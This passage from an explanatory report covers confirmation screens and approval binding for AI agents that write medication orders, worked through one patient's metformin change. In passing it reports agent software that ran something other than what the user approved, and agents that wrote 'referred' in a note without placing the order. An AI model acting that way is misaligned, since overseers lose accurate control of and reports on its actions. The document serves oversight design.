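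That trial tested how many charts a clinician could keep open. A confirmation screen that mixed patients would raise a different problem, because the reviewer would have to check the patient's identity on every line but could approve every line with one click. DEA's one-patient limit on signing is sensible for agents too, but this reasoning supports it more than trial results do.

Two mix-ups are possible for Maria. In one, the agent reads her kidney result but searches for her medication list by name and opens Maria Alvares's instead. If Alvares also takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day, the proposed dose cut looks plausible. Approving it would raise Alvares's blood sugar and leave Maria on a dose that her kidneys may not clear. The software compares patient references, which should stop this proposal before any reviewer sees it.

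In the other, the agent has the right chart, but the physician is thinking of the wrong patient. The physician is seeing Maria Alvares when the proposal for Maria Alvarez appears. Alvares has just said that she feels well and is eating normally, so the physician sees no reason to suspect a passing illness and approves the cut. No software check would catch the mistake, because every reference is correct. The screen can help by stating that the proposal is for someone other than the patient whose chart is open, and by showing the two names and dates of birth together.

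An extra step might also be worth a few seconds here. The software could show both women and ask the physician which one the change is for, instead of asking the physician to copy initials. Adelman's 2013 result gives some reason to expect that this would work better than a plain click, though the trial did not test that question. Asking only when names are similar would avoid delaying most confirmations.

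## Showing the exact change and tying the confirmation to it

Even with the right patient on screen, a reviewer who sees only "Update medications?" doesn't know what the software is about to do. For Maria Alvarez, it could mean a halved metformin dose, a second metformin order, a stopped prescription or a new drug. By the time the screen appears, the agent has chosen one and filled in every field of a tool call. The reviewer needs to see those fields beside the values they will replace.

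Workplace software already asks for confirmations like this, but the amount of detail varies. Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write tools* describes agents that work in applications such as Jira and Salesforce. Before an agent changes anything, the user sees the application, the record if known, and a short description of what the agent plans to do. Clicking Allow then opens an editable preview of the content for some tools but runs others directly, including those that create documents and emails in Google and Microsoft applications. Skipping the preview may be acceptable for a document the user can correct later, but a prescription may reach the pharmacy before anyone corrects it.

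Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), design guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends showing more before the user approves: the proposed change, its possible consequences, the specific items affected and whether the change is reversible. Cloudscape reports no test of this advice, so the argument for it depends on what goes wrong when one of these details is missing.

### Maria's dose change as a request and as a screen

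In FHIR, a medication order is a record called a MedicationRequest, and each one covers a single drug. An agent could change Maria's dose with two requests, one to create the new order and one to stop the old one. The example is slightly simplified, since a working request would also include standard codes for the drug and the route.

```
POST [base]/MedicationRequest

{
  "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
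  "meta": { "security": [{ "code": "AIAST" }] },
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
  "medicationCodeableConcept": { "text": "Metformin 500 mg tablet" },
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/4471902" },
  "authoredOn": "2026-12-01",
  "requester": { "reference": "Practitioner/marias-physician" },
  "reasonReference": [{ "reference": "Observation/egfr-38" }],
  "dosageInstruction": [{
    "text": "One tablet by mouth twice a day",
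    "timing": { "repeat": {
      "boundsPeriod": { "start": "2026-12-02" },
      "frequency": 2, "period": 1, "periodUnit": "d" } },
    "route": { "text": "Oral" },
    "doseAndRate": [{ "doseQuantity": { "value": 500, "unit": "mg" } }]
  }],
  "dispenseRequest": {
    "numberOfRepeatsAllowed": 3,
    "quantity": { "value": 60, "unit": "tablet" }
  },
  "priorPrescription": { "reference": "MedicationRequest/metformin-1000" }
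}

PATCH [base]/MedicationRequest/metformin-1000
If-Match: W/"7"

[{ "op": "replace", "path": "/status", "value": "stopped" }]
```

If only the first request succeeded, Maria would have two active orders that add up to 3,000 mg a day. If only the second succeeded, she would have no metformin order at all. FHIR lets software combine such requests into a transaction, which succeeds or fails as a whole. The reviewer should likewise confirm the pair as one change.

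Few physicians could check that code reliably between appointments. The same information fits in a short table, with the changed values in bold.

| | Current order | New order |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Metformin | Metformin |
| Dose | 1,000 mg (one 1,000 mg tablet) | **500 mg (one 500 mg tablet)** |
| Route | By mouth | By mouth |
| Frequency | Twice a day | Twice a day |
| Total per day | 2,000 mg | **1,000 mg** |
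| Start date | 12 January 2026 | **2 December 2026** |
| Supply | 60 tablets, 1 refill left | **60 tablets, 3 refills (120 days in all)** |
| Status | Active; **stops when you confirm** | **Active when you confirm** |

Below the table, the screen would add three lines and two buttons:

- **Also happens:** the EHR sends the new prescription to Maria's pharmacy, cancels the old one there and posts a notice in her patient portal.
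- **Recorded as:** ordered by you, prepared by the clinic's AI agent.
- **To undo:** cancel before the pharmacy fills the prescription. After that, write a new prescription and call Maria.
- **Buttons:** "Change metformin to 500 mg twice a day" and "Keep current dose".

The dose row gives both milligrams and tablets because either can mislead on its own. Maria takes one tablet twice a day both before and after the change, so a screen that compared only the directions would show no difference, even though the dose had halved. The screen also shows the start date so the physician knows the deadline for explaining the change to Maria, who may still have 1,000 mg tablets at home.

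The supply row shows the total supply so that the reviewer doesn't have to calculate it. HL7's *Resource MedicationRequest*, the page of the FHIR standard that defines these orders, counts refills in addition to the first supply, so sixty tablets with three refills is 240 tablets, or 120 days at two a day. A physician who suspected that Maria's kidney result was temporary might accept a lower dose for two weeks but not for four months.

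The old column also matters because an ordinary update in FHIR replaces the whole entry, so anything the agent leaves out is deleted. If an agent changes a dose this way and omits an instruction to take the tablets with food, that instruction is lost, but a display built only from the fields in the request would not show the loss. The software has to compare the complete old and new entries and list what the change removes.

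The software should also check that the new entry is internally consistent. A FHIR order can hold directions twice, as text for people and as numbers for software. If the text reads "twice a day" and the frequency field holds a 1, the pharmacy may follow one while a dose-checking program uses the other. The software can block such an order without relying on the reviewer to spot the conflict.

### Status, side effects, author and undo

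In FHIR, the status field distinguishes an order that is waiting for a signature ("draft") from one that is in effect ("active"), and a separate intent field distinguishes a proposal from an order. HL7 marks both as fields that change the meaning of the rest of the entry. A third such field, "doNotPerform", turns an order for a drug into an instruction not to give it. A screen that left out these fields could show the right drug and dose and still mislead the reviewer about what would happen next.

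A change can also set off others that the agent never requested. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. The update succeeds, but a database rule also creates a notification that nobody approved. The paper's system, EffectMatch, makes the change provisionally, lists everything that changed, compares the list with what the application approved, and cancels the whole change if the two differ. In tests on 206 business tasks, it let every correct change through and stopped every incorrect one that the researchers introduced.

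Those tasks covered areas such as shopping, customer support and travel. The method would be harder to apply in a hospital, because EffectMatch has to account for every way a change could spread, and an EHR may have thousands of local rules for alerts, messages and billing. It also can't take back a message that has already left the system. For a medication order, the practical version would list the known effects before the reviewer confirms, compare them afterwards with what actually changed, and stop the agent if they differ.

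The author line shows whose name the order will carry. In FHIR, the "requester" is whoever initiated the order and is responsible for activating it. For Maria's prescription, that is her physician. Version 4 of the standard also has a "recorder" field for someone who enters an order on another's behalf, but only a practitioner can be listed there, so the field cannot identify the agent that prepared the order.

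HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide for trial use, offers another place. Systems that follow it must label every entry that AI produced or altered, using the "AIAST" code in Maria's request. HL7 notes in an earlier version that the label doesn't show whether a clinician reviewed the entry. A separate, optional Provenance record can name the AI as author and a person as verifier. Without that record, a colleague who opens Maria's chart in March would learn that AI was involved but not that her physician had checked the dose.

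The undo line has to describe the steps the reviewer would take, because reversing the order in the EHR doesn't affect tablets Maria has already collected. FHIR has no way to delete a past version of an entry, so a reversal adds a new version and leaves the earlier ones in the history.

### What tests of agents' record-writing found in 2026

An agent can find the right facts and still write the wrong entry. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between primary care physicians and specialists, with an average of 27 tool calls per task. The agents worked in a functioning FHIR server with real, de-identified patient records, and the researchers checked the server's contents afterwards.

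OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best when the study appeared in May, completing 46.3 percent of the tasks on a single attempt and 28 percent on all three. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came second, with 31.7 and 18 percent. Liu and colleagues divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints, which let them see where attempts failed.

| Stage of the task | Share of GPT-5.5's failed checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Finding the data | 10.0% |
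| Clinical reasoning | 42.5% |
| Creating orders and referrals | 19.4% |
| Writing the note | 28.1% |

Nine in ten of the failures came at stages after the search for data. These shares aren't failure rates for each stage, because some stages have more checkpoints than others. In a closer comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, outright wrong conclusions were rare. More often, the agent took the right clinical approach but left out a required detail such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

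When an agent failed to create an order or referral, it had usually described the right action in its note but never carried it out. An order that the agent didn't issue won't trigger a confirmation request. If Maria's note reads "referred to nephrology" but the agent has prepared only the dose change, the physician may confirm the change and assume the referral is on its way. The screen should therefore show how many actions the reviewer is confirming, and the software should flag any action in the note that has no matching tool call.

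Agents do much better on shorter tasks. MedAgentBench has 300 tasks, most of which need only one step, such as retrieving a laboratory value or placing an order. *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 93.7 percent of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 91.3 percent and GPT-5.5 on 89.4 percent.

Chen and colleagues trained their own medical model from Kimi-K2.6, an open model that scored 84.7 percent. It often identified the right action but produced an entry that failed because of a missing field, a wrong code or contents that did not match the request. After training on synthetic examples of such entries, their released model scored 94 percent. Developers therefore seem able to reduce malformed entries quickly, and software can catch many of the rest before a reviewer sees them.

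A high MedAgentBench score doesn't show that an order would have reached the record. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) explains that the benchmark's server acknowledges each new entry without saving it, so graders assess only what the agent proposed. The study found that only three of the 300 tasks require a medication order, and it added 15 more to examine drug errors. PhysAssistBench, a test described in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), also only simulates changes to the record.

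Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, sent the same referral to two addresses on a real copy of the benchmark's server. One created the referral and the other returned an error. Agents in the benchmark used both addresses, and the benchmark reported success to them either way.

Their main experiment tested whether an agent writes the same order each time it is given the same case. They ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each, with two small open models at two randomness settings, for 1,000 runs in total. The table counts only tasks in which the agent issued an order at least once.

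| Model and randomness | Tasks with an order | Orders differed between runs | Clinical content differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, low | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, higher | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, low | 21 | 11 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, higher | 43 | 43 | 28 |

In 26 of the 43 tasks in the last row, the agent placed an order on some runs but not on others. The drug differed between runs in five tasks, and the dose in three. In one task, the agent had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. It wrongly entered "118/77" as the systolic (upper) pressure on one run and 118 as the diastolic (lower) pressure on another. On a third run, it correctly entered 77 as the diastolic pressure.

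These rates are weak evidence about the best current agents, because both models were small, compressed to run on a single consumer graphics card, and failed most of the tasks. When a model passed a task on all five runs, the clinical content of its orders was the same each time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests, though GPT-5.5 still ranks first on Liu and colleagues' leaderboard.

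Even occasional differences between runs matter, because if the physician approves a summary such as "halve metformin" and the agent then writes the order, the order may not match what the physician had in mind. The agent needs to write the order first, and the software needs to carry out that same order after the physician confirms it.

### Making the confirmation cover one exact change

European payment law has a rule of this kind, called dynamic linking, in Article 5 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 (chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2018). When a customer pays remotely, the payment provider must show the amount and the payee. The code that authenticates the payment must be specific to both, and the provider may accept it only for that amount and payee. If a customer approves 200 euros for a plumber,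 nobody can use the code to send 2,000 euros or to pay someone else. The regulation doesn't require a particular technology, but it mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as options.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) uses this rule as the template for approving agents' actions. It also reports that some released agent software has run something other than what the user approved.

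A medication order needs a broader link than a payment does. The amount and the payee capture most of what a payer cares about, but a change to the drug, dose, route, frequency, quantity or status can each make an order dangerous. The confirmation therefore has to cover the whole tool call. For Maria's dose change, the steps would be:

1. The agent issues the tool call. The software holds it where the agent can't alter it and computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one digit of the call.
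2. The software builds the display from the stored call and the current record. If the agent's own explanation appears, it sits in a separate box with a label.
3. The physician confirms. The software stores the confirmation with the fingerprint, the physician's identity, the versions of the records involved and an expiry time.
4. Just before acting, the software checks that the fingerprint still matches, that nobody has used the confirmation, that it has not expired and that the relevant records have not changed.
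5. The software marks the confirmation as used and sends the stored call.
6. It then reads the order back from the EHR and shows the physician the result.

The second step matters even when the agent is honest. An agent that intends to halve the dose may describe the change correctly but put 50 mg in the dose field by mistake. If the software builds the screen from the call rather than from the agent's description, the physician sees the 50 mg. Zhang and colleagues apply the same principle in EffectMatch, where the software checks the result against the content shown for approval.

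If the physician changes the dose on the screen, that creates a new call with a new fingerprint, and the software has to redraw the display before accepting a confirmation. DEA's rule for controlled drugs requires a second review when a prescription is changed. This requirement extends that rule to every field of the agent's call.

A confirmation should work only once, even if the action seems to fail. *Agenra* (2026) describes a language for controlling what agents may do, in which each approved call gets a permit that must match the exact operation and its details. The software uses up the permit before it runs the call and does not restore it if the call fails.

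This can mean the physician has to confirm again after a network fault, but it guards against duplicate orders. Even when the agent gets an error, the EHR may have created Maria's order and lost the connection before it could reply. If the agent tried again with the same confirmation, she could end up with two orders. The software should look for the first order and ask for a new confirmation only if it isn't there.

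None of these papers establishes how long a confirmation should remain valid. If the software acts as soon as the physician clicks, a few minutes is enough, and a longer period only leaves more time for the facts to change. A proposal the physician hasn't answered needs a separate time limit. A request to change Maria's dose could reasonably wait until her physician's next working day, but after two weeks the agent should check the record again and prepare a new request.

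Groups of actions are harder to confirm this way. Glean's product can show several proposed changes together, with a preview of each and an "Approve All" button. The payment rule allows something similar for batches. As the European Banking Authority (EBA) quotes it, the authentication must be specific to the total amount and the payees. A payer can compare that total with a payroll budget, but ten dose changes have no meaningful total. A grouped medical confirmation therefore needs a separate fingerprint and a readable before-and-after display for each action.

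### When the record changes before the action

Suppose the agent reads Maria's metformin order on Monday morning, and a colleague of her physician then pauses the drug because Maria has a stomach illness. That afternoon, the physician confirms the new dose. The stored call still matches what the physician saw, so its fingerprint is correct, but the screen's "current order" column is out of date. Carrying out the call would restart the metformin.

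FHIR can check for this on servers that support versions. Such a server gives each entry a new version number whenever it changes, and sends the number in a field called an ETag. In Maria's request, the line `If-Match: W/"7"` means the server will change the old order only if it is still at version 7. The colleague's pause created version 8, so the server would return error 412, "Precondition Failed", and leave the order unchanged. If the two requests are sent as one transaction, the new order also fails. The software can then show the physician what changed and withdraw the old proposal.

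Not every EHR supports this version check. HL7 recommends full version support but does not require it, because many existing systems lack it and would be hard to rebuild. Each server publishes a statement of what it supports, which a hospital can check before connecting an agent. Some health services are stricter. The NHS's *How resources are updated on Spine endpoints using the ReST API*, a specification for England's national health IT system, requires the version check on all updates, and the system rejects any request without one.

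If the server doesn't track versions, the software can reread the order immediately before changing it and compare it with the copy it used for the display. Another user could still change the order between that check and the software's change, but this gap is much shorter than the hours between a proposal and its confirmation.

This problem predates AI agents. CDS Hooks is a standard that lets outside services suggest actions inside an EHR, including changes to an entry. In *Issue #452*, the developer dennispatterson (2018) pointed out that such a suggestion had no place for a version check, even though someone else might change the entry before the clinician accepted it. An agent's proposal may wait far longer than a suggestion that appears during a visit.

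The version check also has a gap, because it protects only the entry the agent is changing. Suppose Maria repeats her blood test and her eGFR comes back at 51. The metformin order is still at version 7, and the old result of 38 is unchanged because the laboratory added the new one as a separate entry. Every version number still matches, even though the new result removes the reason for the dose change.

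To catch this, the software has to repeat the search that produced the supporting fact, in this case "Maria's latest eGFR", and compare the new result with the original. Zhang and colleagues treat approvals similarly. In their invoice example, approval to pay a supplier lapses if someone blocks the supplier before the payment is made, even though the invoice hasn't changed.

It is hard to decide which changes should cancel a confirmation. If any new entry in Maria's chart did, a nurse recording her weight would send the physician back to the screen, and repeated requests encourage approval fatigue. If too few changes did, the order could go ahead despite her new eGFR. For a dose change, it would be reasonable to cancel the confirmation when there is a change to the order itself, the other active medications, allergies or any fact shown on the screen. If a fact was important enough to show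 the reviewer, a newer value should cancel the confirmation.

### What the audit record must keep

Besides the identities of the agent and the reviewer, the log of Maria's dose change should keep the following:

| What the log keeps | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The tool call and its fingerprint | Whether the software carried out the change that the physician confirmed |
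| A copy of the screen | Whether the physician could have seen the date of the blood test |
| Versions of the old order and supporting facts | Whether the proposal was already out of date |
| Times of display, answer and action | Whether the physician had time to read, and whether the confirmation had expired |
| The answer, including edits and refusals | How often physicians correct this agent |
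| The server's reply and the order as saved | Whether the EHR created the order, and whether it matches |

The log needs a copy of the screen because it may not be possible to rebuild it later. FHIR defines a way to retrieve an older version of an entry, but servers don't have to offer it. Even if all the old data is available, a software update may have changed the layout. A warning now at the top of the screen may have been hidden behind a link at the time of confirmation. The copy contains patient data, so it needs the same protection as the chart.

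The Provenance record in HL7's guide could hold much of this. Its full example lists the AI that wrote an entry, the person who verified it, and the clinical data and instructions the AI received, but not what the verifier saw. A hospital that uses the guide would need to add the copy of the screen, for instance as an attached document, and make the Provenance record compulsory for its agents.

It may also need a way for outsiders to check the record. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software packages for running agents and found none that produced an approval record an outside party could verify. If Maria were harmed and the case went to court, the hospital could offer only its own log or the vendor's. A digital signature over the fingerprint, like the one the DEA requires on controlled-drug prescriptions, would let an outside expert confirm that the physician's credentials had been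 used to approve that exact call. The signature would not prove what was on the screen at the time, so the log needs both the signature and the copy.

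## Showing the facts that support the action

Maria Alvarez's physician can now see the right patient and the exact change to her metformin. The physician will recognise it as a change clinicians often make, but can't judge whether Maria needs it without the reasons. Adding only "eGFR 38" would encourage the physician to approve a change that is probably premature, even though that number is in her record and falls in the range where KDIGO recommends halving the dose.

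### Why "eGFR 38" is not enough

Laboratories estimate eGFR from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear. The estimate is reliable only when this level is steady, which it may not be in someone who is dehydrated. Maria's earlier results, with invented dates, show why a steady level matters.

| Blood taken | eGFR | What else the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2025 | 55 | Routine check |
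| 14 April 2026 | 53 | Routine check |
| 6 October 2026 | 52 | Routine check |
| 24 November 2026 | 38 | Nurse's phone note from the day before: vomiting, diarrhoea, probably dehydrated |

Maria's eGFR fell by 3 points in a year and then by 14 in seven weeks. The recent drop may still be permanent, because kidney disease can speed up and a bad illness can do lasting damage. But until she has recovered and repeated the test, the record does not justify a 120-day prescription at half the dose.

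To reach that conclusion, the physician needs the record entries behind the proposal, each with its value, date and source. The date should be the day Maria gave blood. AI Engineer's *AI in healthcare*, a guide for software developers, distinguishes between when a sample is collected, when the laboratory issues the result and when an application receives it. If the laboratory released Maria's result three days later, a screen showing only the release date would make it look as if she had given blood after the worst of her illness.

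The screen must also show the rule the agent applied, the rule's version, and the criterion Maria meets. If it shows "KDIGO 2022: halve metformin at an eGFR of 30 to 44", the physician can ask whether one result is enough to put her in that range.

The screen should show the facts that count against the action beside the facts that support it. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how physicians view AI-supported diagnosis, describes a language model that suggested a large infusion of fluid for a patient whose kidneys had failed after heart failure. Fluid can help kidneys that are short of it, but a failing heart may not cope with the extra volume. A reviewer who saw only the kidney results might well agree with the suggestion.

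Finally, the physician needs to know what the agent looked for and didn't find, and what it didn't check. AI Engineer's guide warns developers that an undocumented condition is unknown, not absent. Maria might be taking ibuprofen, which is sold without a prescription and can reduce kidney function. If the screen shows "No interacting drugs", the physician may not think to ask her about it. "No interacting drugs on the clinic's list; non-prescription drugs not checked" gives the physician a reason to ask.

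The screen should label the agent's inferences separately from entries quoted from the record. "eGFR 38, blood taken 24 November" is a quotation, while "Maria's kidney disease has progressed" is a conclusion the agent drew from it. The nurse's "probably dehydrated" is also an inference, but it came from someone who had spoken to Maria. The software should copy quoted entries directly from the record, for the same reason that it builds the description of the change from the tool call. If the agent retyped them, it could change a date or turn "probably" into "not".

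### The legal test of independent review

US law already distinguishes software whose advice a clinician can check from software that the clinician has to trust. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, decision-support software escapes regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such devices, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated January 29, gives the agency's current reading of them:

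1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments such as heart monitors.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results, the patient's history and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

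For the fourth condition, FDA recommends disclosing the software's purpose and intended users, the information it needs, how developers built and validated it, and the relevant facts about the individual patient. Most of this can go in the product's labelling, but FDA wants the facts about the patient in the software's output, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected values. It also suggests showing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance how the patient's data matched the criteria in a guideline, and giving the guideline's date or version.

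In one FDA example, software that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease meets the condition because it identifies its inputs, shows how the patient fits the guideline's criteria and indicates whether any expected information was missing. In another, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails because the clinician can't tell which information it considered or which variables influenced the result. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but that doesn't help a clinician check a single recommendation.

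Urgent decisions fail the fourth condition whatever the software discloses, because FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. The agency also considers how automated the software is, citing automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA left open which decisions count as time-critical.

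The guidance covers software that makes recommendations, and none of its examples prepares an order and carries it out after a click. The agent in Maria's case might not meet even the third condition, because FDA treats a specific treatment directive as failing it. However, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Maria's physician has at least three reasonable options: halve the dose, pause the drug, or repeat the test first. A screen that offered only the first would look more like a directive than one that listed all three. An agent that changed the dose without any confirmation would be even harder to describe as supporting a clinician's judgement. The exemption covers only recommendations to professionals, so it would not apply if Maria's own agent advised her about the dose.

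FDA has begun to consider agents separately. On August 18, 2026 it released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which proposes no change in policy and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the paper would rate risk by the harm a wrong output could do and by the software's activity. The activity scale runs from general information, through information that directs action, to action under a professional's supervision and then full autonomy. The consultancy Innolitics adds, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), that proposed tests for agents include whether they stop for a person before irreversible actions. Patients, providers and device companies sent hundreds of comments, as Reuter (2026)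 reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

No FDA rule currently specifies which supporting facts an agent's confirmation screen must show. The independent-review test is still a good standard to borrow, because a physician about to change a prescription needs at least as much information as one who is only reading advice.

### Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice

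FDA's test relies on the assumption that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation will use it to find mistakes. Experiments only partly support that assumption.

AI advice often improves clinicians' average performance. *AI Consilium* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for AI second opinions, summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues. Clinicians in the trial diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But clinicians working with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone, so they added little by catching its errors.

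Studies that deliberately include errors in the AI's advice test this more directly. AI Engineer's guide describes an online experiment in which 223 dermatologists assessed 24 cases before and after seeing AI advice. Five pieces of advice were deliberately wrong. Some dermatologists abandoned correct answers after seeing the wrong advice, and some rejected advice that would have helped. *AI Consilium* also cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate. Adding visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

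Linked sources might work better than pictures because a clinician can read them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied this with 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, rated whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and kept or changed their own answer.

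Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the AI's, and gave up 23 right ones. The passages mattered most when the physician and the AI disagreed:

| Situation | What the physician did | No passage seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right | Adopted the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
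| Physician right, AI wrong | Kept their own answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but about two thirds gave up a correct answer when they thought a passage supported the wrong one. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can concern the right disease and drug without containing the evidence needed to support the answer, and that physicians did not reliably notice when that evidence was missing.

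The second row rests on only 48 decisions, and the passages weren't randomly assigned. Physicians may have rated the AI's sources more highly because the AI had already changed their minds. No group saw the AI's answers without sources, so the study can't show how much the sources contributed to the overall gain.

Even so, checking the sources was easier in the study than it would be in a clinic. The software highlighted relevant sentences, the physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue, and the researchers expected each question to take under two minutes. A physician confirming a dose change between appointments could ignore the links.

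*Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a hospital. Its agent, OrthoPilot, searches the hospital's systems for missing patient evidence and links its recommendations to records and guidelines. In a crossover study of 1,870 complex cases, physicians managed 27.2 percent of cases successfully at every stage with OrthoPilot, compared with 16.6 percent without it. The study tested the whole system, so the improvement may come from better recommendations rather than from physicians checking the evidence.

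### Making a mistake cheap to find

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that such results are mixed because an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. If checking the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, a busy person will either skip the check or do without the AI.

Experiments with mazes support this. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022), people looked for the exit with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation was easy to check. These experiments varied how much effort checking took, so they provide better causal evidence than the clinical studies. But few medical decisions have a single right answer that anyone can check as easily as a path through a maze.

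The clinical results partly fit the argument. A heatmap marks the part of an X-ray that influenced the AI, but the radiologist still has to decide what that part shows. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which heatmaps made radiologists quicker to defer to the AI's diagnoses, whether right or wrong. Their own result is harder to reconcile with the argument, because physicians could read the highlighted passages quickly but often became more confident in a wrong answer. A quick check is useful only if it gives a different result when the AI is wrong than when it is right.

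*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring how well a justification helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In its experiments, adding outside information suited to the subject improved scores on this measure. More persuasive wording could have made people more confident without making them better at spotting mistakes.

A practical test for including a fact on a confirmation screen is whether it would look different if the proposal were wrong. The KDIGO passage fails this test because it would support the dose cut equally well whether Maria's kidneys had declined for good or she had been dehydrated for a week. The date of the sample beside the nurse's note passes, because in a real decline there would probably be no such note. The earlier values also pass, since a steady slide from 52 to 45 to 38 would suggest something quite different from a sudden drop, and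 a physician can compare them in a few seconds.

The physician can't easily check some parts of the decision. Fok argues that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever form the explanation takes. The physician can't tell from a screen whether KDIGO chose the right threshold, or whether Maria would do better on another drug. The screen can show the rule and that it applies to her, but the rest depends on the physician's training.

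### Finding the facts the agent left out

An agent that overlooked the nurse's note when making its proposal will also leave it out of the explanation. Asking the agent to list objections to its own proposal may help, but the reviewer would still depend on the agent's original search. Having the software run a fixed search for each type of action is safer. Before any dose change based on kidney function, the software could retrieve the last four eGFR results, notes from the two weeks around the latest sample, and the current medication list. It would show these whether or not the agent had used them.

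An explanation can also leave out facts that the agent did use. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, address this by removing a piece of evidence and running the case again. Their system, Decision2Care, gives a probability for each option instead of writing out its reasoning. It reached the recorded diagnosis in 86.5 percent of 546 past emergency admissions. When the researchers removed two pancreatic enzyme results, its accuracy on pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points. Removing the imaging reports made no difference to those cases, so the diagnosis depended on the enzyme results rather than the imaging.

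Software could do the same for Maria by running her case with and without the nurse's note. If the agent proposes the same cut both times, the note probably did not influence the proposal, and the screen can warn the physician that the agent may not have considered it. Decision2Care needs about two seconds per case, while the language-model agents in the comparison took more than 90. The longer wait would be acceptable for proposals that agents prepare overnight, but hardly during a visit. Bao and colleagues did not test whether seeing the results helps a reviewer catch mistakes.

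### What must be visible at once

One objection to showing more facts is that every added line makes the others less likely to be read. Software makers raised this objection to DEA's prescription screen. A physician who has to read a page of evidence for each dose change will soon stop reading. In its guidance, FDA also advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available.

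This is a reason to divide the facts between two levels. Anything that could change the answer has to be visible before the physician confirms, because nobody opens a link to look for a problem they don't suspect. Material for following up a doubt can wait behind a click. On Maria's screen, the division could look like this:

| Visible at once | One click away |
|---|---|
| **Latest result:** eGFR 38, blood taken 24 November 2026, final | The laboratory's full report, with creatinine |
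| **Earlier results:** 52 in October, 53 in April, 55 a year ago | A graph of every result |
| **Counts against:** nurse's phone note, 23 November, "vomiting, diarrhoea, probably dehydrated" | The whole note |
| **Not found:** a repeat kidney test, or any note that she has recovered | What the software searched, and when |
| **Not checked:** non-prescription drugs; records from other hospitals | Which sources the agent can't open |
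| **Rule:** KDIGO 2022, halve metformin at an eGFR of 30 to 44; one result in range | The passage from the guideline |
| **Agent's inference:** her kidney function has declined | The agent's full explanation, and how its developers tested it |

The agent's explanation comes last, after the evidence it interprets, so that the physician can form a view first. The screen should always include a line for facts that count against the action. If the search finds none, the line should read "none found in the last four results or two weeks of notes", which shows the physician how far the search went. A blank line could mean either that the software found nothing or that it never searched.

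The screen should also offer the better options, "Repeat the kidney test first" and "Pause metformin and repeat the test", as buttons alongside approve and refuse. A physician who can only approve or refuse the cut may approve it for fear of doing nothing about a low result. Each new button would create its own tool call, which the physician would confirm in the usual way.

The number of facts on the screen should depend on how many could reverse the decision, so seven lines are too many to require for every action. Moving a routine appointment might need only the reason and the patient's stated preference, while a change to a blood thinner could need more lines than Maria's case did.

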